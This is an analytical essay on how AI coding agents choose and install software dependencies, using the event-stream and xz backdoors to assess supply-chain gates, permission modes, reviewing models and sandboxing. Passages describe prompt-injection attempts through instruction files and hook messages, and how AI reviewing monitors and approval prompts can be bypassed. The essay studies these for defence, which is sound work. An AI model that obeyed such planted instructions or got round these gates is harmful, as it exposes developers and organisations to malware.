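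Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six systems for distributing code, including npm, PyPI and GitHub Actions. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without it. The researchers left out runs in which the agent did not use the package they had in mind.

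Without YUL, Opus chose a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, both models started with a stale version in the same number of runs, but Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of its 42 and DeepSeek in 52 of its 54.

GitHub Actions raised these averages a lot. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Both agents chose stale versions in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, because they relied on memory and had no install command that would fetch the newest version. Neither agent chose a stale version of the expected package on npm or PyPI, mostly because they used commands that fetch the latest release. So on npm, an agent without YUL tends to take the newest version, which is what a waiting period is meant to prevent.

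YUL failed in five runs. In two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as untrustworthy because the message mentioned versions newer than the model's training data and looked like an attempt at manipulation. In two others, Opus declared the dependency in a part of the file that YUL does not read. In the fifth, Opus kept an older version for compatibility.

The study measured whether a version was the latest, which does not establish that it was safe, since the latest version may be malicious and an older one may have no known vulnerability. During the hours when a compromised version of Axios was the newest, YUL's rule would have rejected the previous, clean version and recommended the compromised one. YUL does not cover Linux packages, but its rule, applied to xz, would have required a backdoored version for more than a month.

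YUL would have helped some users of event-stream, but only by luck. From 16 September 2018 the latest version was 4.0.0, which did not contain flatmap-stream. YUL would have rejected a range that allowed only version 3 and sent the agent to 4.0.0 instead. It would not have protected a project that got event-stream through nodemon or another package, because YUL checks only the dependencies that the agent declares.

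Sharma and colleagues correctly object that cooldowns keep projects on old versions for days longer, but this matters little next to the delays that YUL is meant to fix. In the study, agents used version 4 of a common GitHub component when version 7 was available. The paper also cites an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. A project could wait seven days after each release before updating and still be far more up to date than that.

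One rule could serve both aims by requiring the newest release that is at least seven days old, unless an independent advisory lists a newer one as fixing a vulnerability. It would reject both years-old versions that an agent suggests from memory and versions released the same day.

YUL and npm's waiting period can already work together when the agent specifies a version range. YUL accepts any range that includes the latest release, and npm, if set to wait seven days, can then install the newest version in that range that is old enough. The two tools conflict when the agent names one exact version, because YUL requires the latest release, which npm may still block. For GitHub Actions, YUL recommends the exact commit of the latest release, so it would need to apply the waiting period itself before recommending a commit.

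## How coding agents choose and install dependencies

Taylor and colleagues designed ZitPit on the assumption that a coding agent may install outside code before anyone has reviewed it. Whether it does depends on the product and its settings. Even when an agent asks first, the user usually approves a command without seeing which packages it will install.

### One task, from request to pull request

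Suppose a developer asks an agent to let users of a web app export their data as a spreadsheet. The agent could write the code itself, use a package the project already has, or add a new one. The table shows how the task would proceed through npm if the agent added a package.

| Step | What happens | What settles the outcome | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The agent picks a package | The model's training, plus any documentation or search results it reads | By specifying a package in the request |
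| Command | The agent edits package.json or runs an install command | The agent's approval settings | By refusing the command, if the agent asks |
| Resolution | npm turns version ranges into exact versions, including those of transitive dependencies | Ranges written by the maintainers of other packages | Nowhere, unless someone has set a rule in advance |
| First use | Tests and builds load the new code | The agent's next commands | By refusing those commands, if the agent asks |
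| Pull request | The agent proposes its changes, and a CI host installs everything again | The project's review rules | By reading the changes to package.json and the lockfile |

Most teams expect a person to check dependencies at the pull request, which is the last step. A reviewer can still keep a bad package out of the product then, but its code may already have run on the developer's machine and the CI host. Review at this stage would have been early enough to protect Copay's users from flatmap-stream, because the harmful stages needed a release build, but it would be too late to stop malware that steals passwords during installation.

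Flatmap-stream 0.1.1 entered projects at the resolution step, where neither a person nor an agent chooses anything. In October 2018, an agent reinstalling a project that depended on event-stream 3 could have installed flatmap-stream 0.1.1 without making any mistake in choosing a package.

### What Claude Code and Codex ask first

Claude Code has a Manual mode, which asks the user before running most commands, and an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in September 2026 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans normally started in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans started in Manual mode.

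By default, auto mode lets the agent install dependencies listed in a project's lockfile or manifest (a file such as package.json). A developer on one of those plans can therefore ask for a feature without being asked about the install. The reviewing model blocks some riskier commands, such as downloading a program from the web and running it immediately, or using a public registry when the company has its own.

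Anthropic withholds the results of commands from the reviewing model so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it. This is sensible, but it means the model judges an install command without seeing the code it downloads. A command to install Copay's declared dependencies in October 2018 would have looked routine. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

OpenAI's Codex was stricter about installs on a developer's own machine, at least in May 2026. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex ran commands in a sandbox without network access and asked before running anything that needed it. This would normally have included downloading a package from npm. Users could pass these approval requests to a reviewing model, which checked for data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. A new release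 from an unfamiliar publisher might not match any of these.

The cloud version of Codex installed a project's specified dependencies during a setup phase with network access, and then the agent worked offline by default. Secrets such as passwords were available during setup, but OpenAI removed them before the agent started. Removing them protected the secrets well from an agent that someone had misled, but less well from a malicious dependency, which would arrive during setup, when the secrets were still available.

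Nobody reviews installs of declared dependencies in Claude Code's auto mode, and the same is probably true of the setup phase in Codex's cloud version. It is not true of Claude Code's Manual mode or Codex's default settings on a laptop, though both products let users switch approvals off. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that the same model could refuse a harmful installation instruction in one product and follow it in another.

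### What agents change in real projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories across seven package ecosystems. For every dependency a pull request added or updated, the study checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

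| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests examined | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Share of changes that were updates | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a fixed version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
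| Known vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Additions made up 45% of the agents' changes and removals 29.5%. Based on the totals, about 47% of the human changes were additions, so the two groups added packages at similar rates and differed more in how often they updated them.

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did, a difference of roughly eight per thousand choices. Their vulnerable choices were also harder to repair, since more of them needed a major upgrade, which may break existing code. The need for major upgrades suggests that the agents often picked versions from much older release lines, which fits the stale choices that the YUL study found. The vulnerabilities that people introduced were more often critical (23.3%, against 12.0% for agents).

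Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This may not be a fair comparison, because Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had worked on similar tasks. The number of dependency changes suggests they had not, since human pull requests averaged nearly ten each and the agents' averaged fewer than two. Someone who sets out to update a project's old packages will fix many vulnerabilities, whereas an agent that adds a spreadsheet export probably won't fix any. The study also appeared in early January 2026, so its agents are old by the standards of the field.

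The study is also limited as evidence about malicious releases because its method relies on published advisories. Neither flatmap-stream 0.1.1 nor xz 5.6.0 had one before its backdoor was discovered, so the method would have counted both as safe choices. The study also looked only at dependencies that projects declared, and flatmap-stream usually arrived as a transitive one. The 2.46% figure is a reason to check agents' choices against vulnerability lists, but it does not measure how often agents install malware.

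### Tool packages and advance permission

Agents also use packages as tools for their own work. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for programs called MCP servers that give agents extra abilities, such as searching a database. A project's configuration file may specify an npm package to run as the server. If the file doesn't specify the package's version, the agent's software may fetch a newer release the next time it starts the server.

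*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) reports a September 2026 scan of 2,660 public repositories that contained agent setups (combinations of instructions, tools and permissions). The scan found an MCP package without a fixed version in 260 of them, or 9.8%. Among the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration, the share was 24.5%. An entry with no version places no limit on which version can be installed, whereas event-stream's range for flatmap-stream excluded version 0.2.0.

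Some of the setups also granted broad permissions in advance. In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings let an agent run any shell command or gave it wide access to a program that can run other code. In 101 (3.8%), a skill (a reusable set of instructions for an agent) approved a similarly broad range of commands. An agent with these permissions could install a package without asking anyone.

Altogether, 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one of these problems. Nearly two thirds of them had an unpinned tool package, and only 165 had broad advance permission, so the 15.4% overstates the share of agents that can run anything without approval.

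Kapner and colleagues did not measure what happened when the agents ran, and a permission in a file may have no effect. Claude Code, for instance, ignores blanket permissions to run shell commands while it is in auto mode. The researchers' scanner also wrongly flagged a permission for a common file-search program, even though Claude Code does not automatically approve the dangerous uses of that program. The separate script they wrote to check the scanner missed the error. Correcting it removed 62 findings.

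The sample also favoured repositories that advertise agent tools and excluded the simplest setups. The results are a good list of settings to check, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all coding agents has these problems.

### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. If someone later registers the invented name and publishes malware under it, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

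Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live npm and PyPI registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. For JavaScript, 1.7% to 2.9% of mentions were invented, a lower rate than for Python.

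An earlier study that used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The best models have therefore barely improved, but DeepSeek V3.2, the one openly available model that Churilov tested, now does about as well as the commercial models. His first estimates were about a quarter higher than his final ones because he had counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that loads it.

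npm cannot install a package that nobody has published, so most invented names install nothing. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of these, on npm, carried malware, and npm removed it. A model had already invented that name before the malicious publisher owned it, though the publisher may have chosen it independently. Churilov reports no installs of the package. He did not inspect the contents of 22 of the other packages, so more of them may carry malware.

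Suppose 4% of the packages a model recommends do not exist, and 1% of those names are registered within six months. About one recommendation in 2,500 would then lead to a newly registered package, and most of these packages would probably be harmless. The risk would be higher if attackers targeted the names that models invent most often. Churilov accidentally tested something close to this when a list of names that all five models invent became public. He found no sign that publication led to more registrations, but his sample was too small for him to detect anything short of a large increase.

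The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Models can evidently keep recommending a name after its package is gone.

The models Churilov tested answered single questions, while an agent can look up a package before installing it, which he acknowledges could eliminate the problem. But confirming that a package exists, as YUL does, is not always enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models run on personal computers and reports that half of the wrong names they produced already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Some of its 300 prompts were meant to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer mistakes.

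Developers asked for event-stream and xz by their correct names. Both were real packages with long histories, and a model with perfect knowledge of the registry would have recommended them too. An invented name is in one respect easier to catch, because a first-seen record would flag it whichever key the record used, even the package name, which failed to flag xz.

### Has an agent installed a malicious release?

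A harmless test provides the clearest evidence that agents install unknown code inside companies. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report about researchers at an Israeli startup who examined 8,265 files that websites publish to guide AI systems through their documentation. In 120 of them, the documentation referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

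The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when they ran. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also reported which programs had started each install, and these reports showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. This shows that agents run such installs on company machines. It is unclear from the quoted passage how many of these installs a person had approved.

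There is much less evidence of agents installing real malware. In an article about the risks that the security nonprofit OWASP lists for AI agents, Nesbitt repeats a claim that coding agents automatically installed a poisoned npm release associated with Nx, a build tool. The release reportedly stole login keys and access tokens. He does not identify the agents or the organisations affected, so the claim is plausible but still needs confirmation.

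He also mentions a malicious MCP server on npm that imitated the email service Postmark and secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. He writes that agents installed it but doesn't say whether they chose it themselves or a person had added it to their configuration, so the case doesn't show that an agent chose malware.

Several better-documented attacks targeted people who use agents. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also describes the October attack on Cursor's marketplace, in which programmers installed or updated the tampered extension themselves, rather than having Claude Code choose or install it.

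A case from the same month is more relevant to agents because the attacker tried to make one install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file, found in a Downloads folder, that contained the instructions for Codex. The security company Forever Security published its analysis on 22 October.

The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. An agent normally works through its user's account, so a registry's download count would not distinguish the agent's installs from the user's. The Israeli researchers could tell them apart because they had designed their packages to report which one had installed them. After a real attack, investigators might find the malicious package on a laptop but have no record of whether the user or the agent had installed it.

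### How much review do people provide?

Hardly any developers read every dependency, so it would be unfair to compare agents with one who does. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier research showing that developers judge packages by reputation instead of reviewing their code, and event-stream had an excellent reputation. They also cite a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

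No event-stream user is known to have stopped the attack at install, although Snyk counted millions of downloads. The people who packaged xz for Linux distributions had more time and expertise than a typical npm user, and they also let the backdoor in. An agent that approved either package would have done no worse than the people who faced the same decision.

A human check at the install prompt can still stop some attacks, because the reviewer may notice a misspelled name, an unfamiliar source, or a package the task does not need. But the command "npm install" may install several hundred packages without naming any of them in the prompt. The prompt would have shown nothing suspicious for flatmap-stream.

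People did better after installation. Jayden Seric investigated an odd warning and Andres Freund a slow login, though neither fault had stopped their work. Agents read the output of their commands and can investigate it, so Nesbitt goes too far in arguing that a developer might notice a suspicious script in the output of an install command while an agent won't. But an agent that is busy with a feature may well continue past a warning that doesn't block the task, and its user may never see the warning. If agents take over most of this work, fewer people will be able to notice the kind of fault that exposed both backdoors.

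Agents also make it easier to install more packages more often. Nesbitt describes an agent that regenerates a lockfile while repairing a broken build, which makes the package manager resolve the version ranges again. In October 2018, that would have moved a project from the clean flatmap-stream 0.1.0 to the malicious 0.1.1. A developer could also have regenerated the lockfile, but an agent can do it within minutes of a request, and several agents can work on different projects at once.

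The extra installs matter most for attacks that last only hours. If a malicious release is available for three hours, a fleet of agents starting fresh environments all day will probably install it, while a developer who installs packages once a week will probably miss it. The extra installs would have made less difference to event-stream, whose malicious dependency was available for 52 days. None of these sources measures how many installs agents add. The pull request data doesn't show this number either, because an agent may install the same dependencies many times without changing any of them.

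An agent may also have more passwords and access tokens available than its user would need for the same task. Nesbitt says this is often the case, but gives no figures. A malicious package runs with whatever access the install command has, so an agent connected to a company's cloud accounts could expose them along with the developer's own files. A sandboxed agent without those credentials could expose less than a developer working normally on a laptop.

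These differences would have had little effect on how either attack entered the supply chain, since both attackers already had the right to publish. The flatmap-stream code needed only a release build of Copay, which an agent or a person could have started with the same command. It didn't depend on finding a developer's credentials.

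## What the two cases imply for gates on coding agents

A first-seen record could have missed the event-stream and xz backdoors in several ways, most of which depend on how an organisation sets up the record. A gate for coding agents can avoid those setup mistakes. It also has to be placed where an agent cannot easily bypass it, and it needs a way to make decisions when no person is available.

### Six requirements and the facts behind them

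| Requirement | Fact behind it |
|---|---|
| Identify each artifact by its digest | Approving the name flatmap-stream in September 2018 would also have let in the malicious 0.1.1 in October |
| Cover transitive dependencies | Event-stream 3.3.6 stayed the same while the package beneath it turned malicious |
| Treat an update to a trusted package as a new arrival | Linux distributions had shipped xz for years before 5.6.0 |
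| Record who published each release | Both projects had a new publisher before the attack, 30 days ahead for event-stream and 343 for xz |
| Keep approvals revocable | Distributions that had accepted xz 5.6.0 had to undo that decision a month later |
| Give separate permission to download, build and run | The flatmap-stream code acted during release builds and the xz script during package builds, so neither needed an install script |

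A digest is useful only if a mismatch stops the install. According to Kochan's *pnpm 11.4*, when a downloaded file did not match the digest in the lockfile, pnpm, an alternative to npm, used to log an error, go back to the registry and overwrite the digest. The install now fails instead.

A lockfile from another machine can also weaken a gate, for example if a cloud agent generated it under looser rules than the developer's laptop applies. According to the *pnpm 11.1.3* release notes, pnpm now rechecks every lockfile entry against the current age and publisher rules before it downloads anything.

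pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes an optional rule that blocks a release if the evidence of who published it is weaker than for earlier releases. The rule could catch an attacker with stolen credentials who publishes from a laptop when the project normally uses npm's Trusted Publishing. It would not flag a new maintainer who follows the project's usual process, as Jia Tan did.

Thomson (2026), in *What Is a Dependency Firewall?*, recommends looking for several warning signs together. Event-stream 3.3.6 would have shown three of those he lists to a team updating from 3.3.4: a change of maintainer, a release from a previously inactive project, and an unfamiliar new dependency. That would have been a good reason to involve a person. But a helpful volunteer who revives an abandoned package can easily produce the same signs.

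Approvals for agents often last too long. According to a security analysis of agent skills and plugins described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a single approval that persists indefinitely is among the most severe threats. Withdrawing an approval only prevents future installs, so the gate must also list the machines that already have the file.

npm version 12 partly separates downloading from running. When a package has an unapproved install script, npm skips the script, prints a warning and lets the install succeed, according to Socket. An optional setting makes the install fail, which is pnpm's default. Failure suits agents better, because an agent may carry on past a warning. The gate also needs separate rules for what may go into a build and what may go into a public release.

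### Where a gate can stand

| Place | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Package manager setting | Versions, digests, ages and install scripts throughout the dependency tree | Software installed with other tools; anything, if the agent can edit the setting |
| Internal registry or proxy | Every package that people or agents request through it | Direct downloads, unless the network blocks them |
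| Agent hook, a program that runs before an agent's action | The command or file edit, and the task it belongs to | Transitive dependencies, and anything a script installs later |
| CI check | Changes to package.json and the lockfile before they join the shared code | Code that has already run on a developer's machine |
| Isolated build environment | The files that code changes and the connections it attempts | Code waiting for conditions that the build does not meet |

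Hooks are good at catching an agent's own mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that a hook built by Bagmar and Saraf caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. It blocked install commands for Python packages that were misspelled, nonexistent, from an untrusted source or known to be vulnerable. Flatmap-stream 0.1.1 fit none of these categories. The hook also checks only commands, so it misses dependencies that the agent writes directly into a file. YUL checks both commands and files, but it cannot read dependency lists generated at runtime, which Python's older setup files can produce.

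A hook must also make clear where its refusal comes from. Claude Code instructs the model to treat hook messages as if they came from the user, and Opus followed YUL's suggestions without questioning them. OpenCode presented the same messages as ordinary error text, and DeepSeek treated them as a possible attack in 11 runs. A clear explanation helps the agent find an acceptable alternative, but the hook must enforce the block even if the model rejects the explanation.

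An internal proxy depends less on the agent's cooperation. If the network allows package downloads only through the proxy, the proxy receives requests for both direct and transitive dependencies, whoever started the install. Its record may not show which task needed the package, so it is more useful alongside the hook's record.

The public registry could also delay distributing new releases. Paterson questions why publishing and distribution have to happen together. A delay at npm would protect organisations without a gate of their own, provided that scanners could find the problem before anyone used the release.

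A gate in any of these places helps little if it handles only language packages such as npm's. Xz reached most machines through Linux distributions, container images and tools such as Homebrew. An agent that installs a system package, or starts a container from a ready-made image, may never contact the npm proxy. Covering xz would have required a controlled source for system packages and a list of the packages inside each image. Thomson recommends checking packages during the image build and keeping evidence of the approved versions and sources.

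### An agent adds a spreadsheet library

Suppose a coding agent adds a spreadsheet-export library with 40 transitive dependencies. The organisation's gate has a seven-day waiting period and a record of everything the organisation's other projects use. The numbers in this example are invented, but current tools could largely apply the rules.

| Arrivals | Number | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
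| Same digest as an artifact with a valid approval | 24 | Lets them run |
| New digest, at least seven days old, with no install script, recent change of publisher or scanner warning | 10 | Builds and tests them without secrets or network access, then lets them run if the results are normal |
| Less than seven days old, but an older approved version fits the range | 3 | Installs the older version |
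| Less than seven days old, with no older version that fits | 1 | Holds it until the seven days are over |
| Unapproved install script | 1 | Downloads it and asks a person about the script |
| Recent change of publisher | 1 | Asks a person |
| The spreadsheet library itself, which is new to the organisation | 1 | Asks a person |

So the gate passes 37 of the 41 arrivals automatically, holds one and sends three to a person. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with the rest of the task, or try an earlier version of the library that does not need the held release. The person should get one request that covers all three and shows who published each package and what changed.

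This policy would probably have admitted flatmap-stream 0.1.1. After the seven-day wait, the gate would have tested it and found no install script, known malware or change of publisher. The gate could have stopped it only if the test treated the encryption warning as abnormal. If the gate had covered system packages, xz 5.6.0 would have passed in much the same way.

A longer wait for public releases than for development would have done better. With a one-week wait for development and a 60-day wait for customer releases, Copay's developers could have tested flatmap-stream 0.1.1, but npm would have removed it before they could ship it in the wallet app. But 60 days is easy to choose now that we know how long these two attacks lasted. The rule would also delay any feature that needed a new dependency, because a team should ship the same version it tests.

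### Who decides when nobody is watching

If an agent works overnight, a request for approval may go unanswered until morning. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when another program starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or hook has allowed it. The task may fail as a result.

Fixed rules give the same result every time. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely*, for instance, shows developers how to configure Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, to block install scripts and refuse releases less than three days old. Such rules need to be simple, because a gate with dozens of options would probably run on its defaults in most organisations. Tanaka and colleagues found that 97.2% of the configurations that kept a Dependabot cooldown set one general delay, while fewer than 10% used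 any of the separate delays for major, minor or patch updates.

A second AI model can judge cases that the rules do not cover. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's reviewing model with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the model's rate did not change.

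Anthropic ran this study to support its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own files than with projects they didn't care about. The comparison is also weak evidence about malicious packages, because the danger in the study was visible in the command. A second model would have to inspect the package itself to judge a release such as flatmap-stream 0.1.1.

People seem to get tired of approving things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those are probably for safe actions. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than unsafe, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal they can understand.

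*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help, since the rate was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who had not.

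The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it cannot show what causes careless approval. But developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of risky action, including privileged commands and access to secrets. A gate could similarly show how a new release differs from the last approved one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear (some reports involved both). For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

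Sending more decisions to a person can therefore make a gate less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request. It did not test real reviewers, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits the model. In the spreadsheet example, asking about three packages is probably safer than asking about all 41.

### False alarms and late fixes

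The work a gate creates depends heavily on how well its automatic checks perform. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial at a large software company that used 1,596 packages. The researchers set their detector to tolerate a high false alarm rate of 10%, but it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, which they estimate would take a security team a few minutes. That is encouraging for a company with a security team, but in a small project the same person might have to investigate the alarms, fix the code and supervise the agents.

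Delaying an update can do more harm when the update fixes a security flaw. Madhavapeddy's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (August 2026) reported that attempts to exploit a flaw began reaching a website about ten minutes after developers shared the fix for discussion. Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, wrote that working through a fix normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. Attackers can therefore start before the fixed release exists, and a team that waits another week to install it stays exposed for that week too.

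After PHP's emergency fixes in October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) similarly said that a vulnerability remains a risk wherever people have not installed the update or otherwise dealt with it. npm now warns when its minimum age rule blocks a security fix. In an unattended run, that warning needs to reach someone who can approve an exception.

A gate that every install has to pass through can also break down, and then nobody can install anything. Taylor and colleagues count slow approvals, emergency overrides and outages as security problems, because people will bypass a gate that gets in their way too often.

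### Guidance and products in 2026

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends many of the same controls: a minimum package age enforced by a hook or CI check, a list of approved packages, and an automatic flag when an agent changes a lockfile. It also advises running agents in isolated environments with limited network access and temporary credentials.

OpenSSF (2025) takes a lighter approach. Its guide explains how to give AI code assistants written instructions on security, including the safety of dependencies. These instructions are easy to write and may prevent some bad choices, but they do not block anything. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the guide recommends telling agents to prefer the latest stable release, which, like YUL's rule, can favour a malicious release on the day it is published.

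The package manager pnpm now blocks releases less than a day old by default. npm has an equivalent rule, but it is off by default, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

Several companies offer package firewalls, which screen packages before installation. Thomson, who works for one of them, Aikido Security, says the firewalls should apply the same policies to agents and human developers. He suggests starting in monitoring mode, then blocking only the most clearly malicious packages. Replit's *Package Firewall* describes a service that is on by default for installs by both users and Replit's agent, and that relies on Socket to identify bad packages. Datadog offers a free tool meant mainly to block every package that its data sources list as malicious, but those sources would not have listed either backdoor before it was discovered.

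JFrog sells Artifactory, which companies use as an internal package store. JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* announces a preview feature called Agent Package Resolution for Claude Code and Cursor. At the start of a session, the feature gives the agent the address of the company's store. A setup command then points the machine's package managers there, and the store applies the company's rules to each request.

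JFrog claims that an agent that ignores the first two steps will still go through the third. That is true only if the agent's request reaches the store. An agent that downloads directly from npm would bypass the third step unless the company's network blocked npm. The feature also covers only the package types the customer has selected. JFrog's announcement gives no test results to support its claim of complete enforcement.

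Independent tests mostly cover malware detectors, which are only one part of a gate. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular harmless npm packages. The detectors caught between 44% and 99% of the malicious packages, and between 50% and 99.9% of the packages they flagged were malicious. The share of flagged packages that are malicious would be much lower in normal use, where malicious releases are rare.

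A language model that compared each package with reports of earlier malware had the best overall result. Another tool used the same model without those reports, and its detection rate was 49 percentage points lower. This is a good reason to give a reviewing model evidence as well as code, though reports of old attacks may help less with new kinds of attack.

Detectors did worst on malware that checks its surroundings before acting, catching 51.7% of it on average. The flatmap-stream and xz code both made such checks. Detectors may catch even less malware from a patient attacker, because the test could include only malware that somebody had already found.

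### Do these attacks justify a gate?

The two cases are weak support for a gate meant mainly to block malicious releases. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malware in their collection did not try to evade detection. A malware list and a wait of a few days should stop many such attacks, including the hijacked Axios releases, but would have missed event-stream and xz. Someone who wants to justify blocking would do better to cite Axios, and should weigh the benefit against the daily burden of false alarms and late fixes.

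The case for keeping a record is stronger. A record linking each Copay release to the digests of the packages used to build it could have kept the company from first stating, wrongly, that no public release was affected. It would not have recovered any stolen keys, but users could have moved their money sooner. A similar record for xz could have shortened the search for affected machines and images.

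Such a record is more useful with coding agents, because people may not know what an agent installed. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. In more than half of the survey's answers about what would justify giving agents more freedom, developers wanted the agents' actions to be limited, visible or reversible. A gate can help with all three even when it fails to recognise malware.

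People may treat an "approved" entry as proof that a package is safe. The entry should list the checks the package passed, so that later readers do not mistake an automatic approval for a human review.

### Limits on secrets and network access

If the gate admits malicious code, the next defence is to limit what the code can reach. An agent can install packages in a temporary environment that contains no passwords or publishing keys and can connect only to the internal package store. Malware that steals credentials would then have little to steal and nowhere to send it. The remote-control program installed in the Axios attack would also have had trouble contacting the attacker.

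These limits would have done much less against flatmap-stream, whose second stage needed no secrets or network connection to alter Copay's app. Making the build's dependencies read-only might have stopped that step, if Copay's release process could work that way. The theft happened on users' phones and computers, so no restriction on Copay's build server could have stopped it once the infected app had shipped.

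A build without network access would still have produced the backdoored xz library. But the backdoor was useful only if the attacker could connect to a server's SSH service. An agent's environment can usually block such connections, and an organisation can restrict SSH on its servers to a private network. Either limit would have kept the attacker from using the backdoor directly from the internet. Temporary credentials with few permissions would have limited what an intruder could reach next.

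Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. A team can reduce that work by sandboxing the installation step first, since it usually needs access to little more than the package store and the project's own files. The team can also discard the environment after each task, as Sourceware did with its test containers after the xz disclosure. This would remove any malicious package installed there, but the team would still have to check whatever the agent had built.
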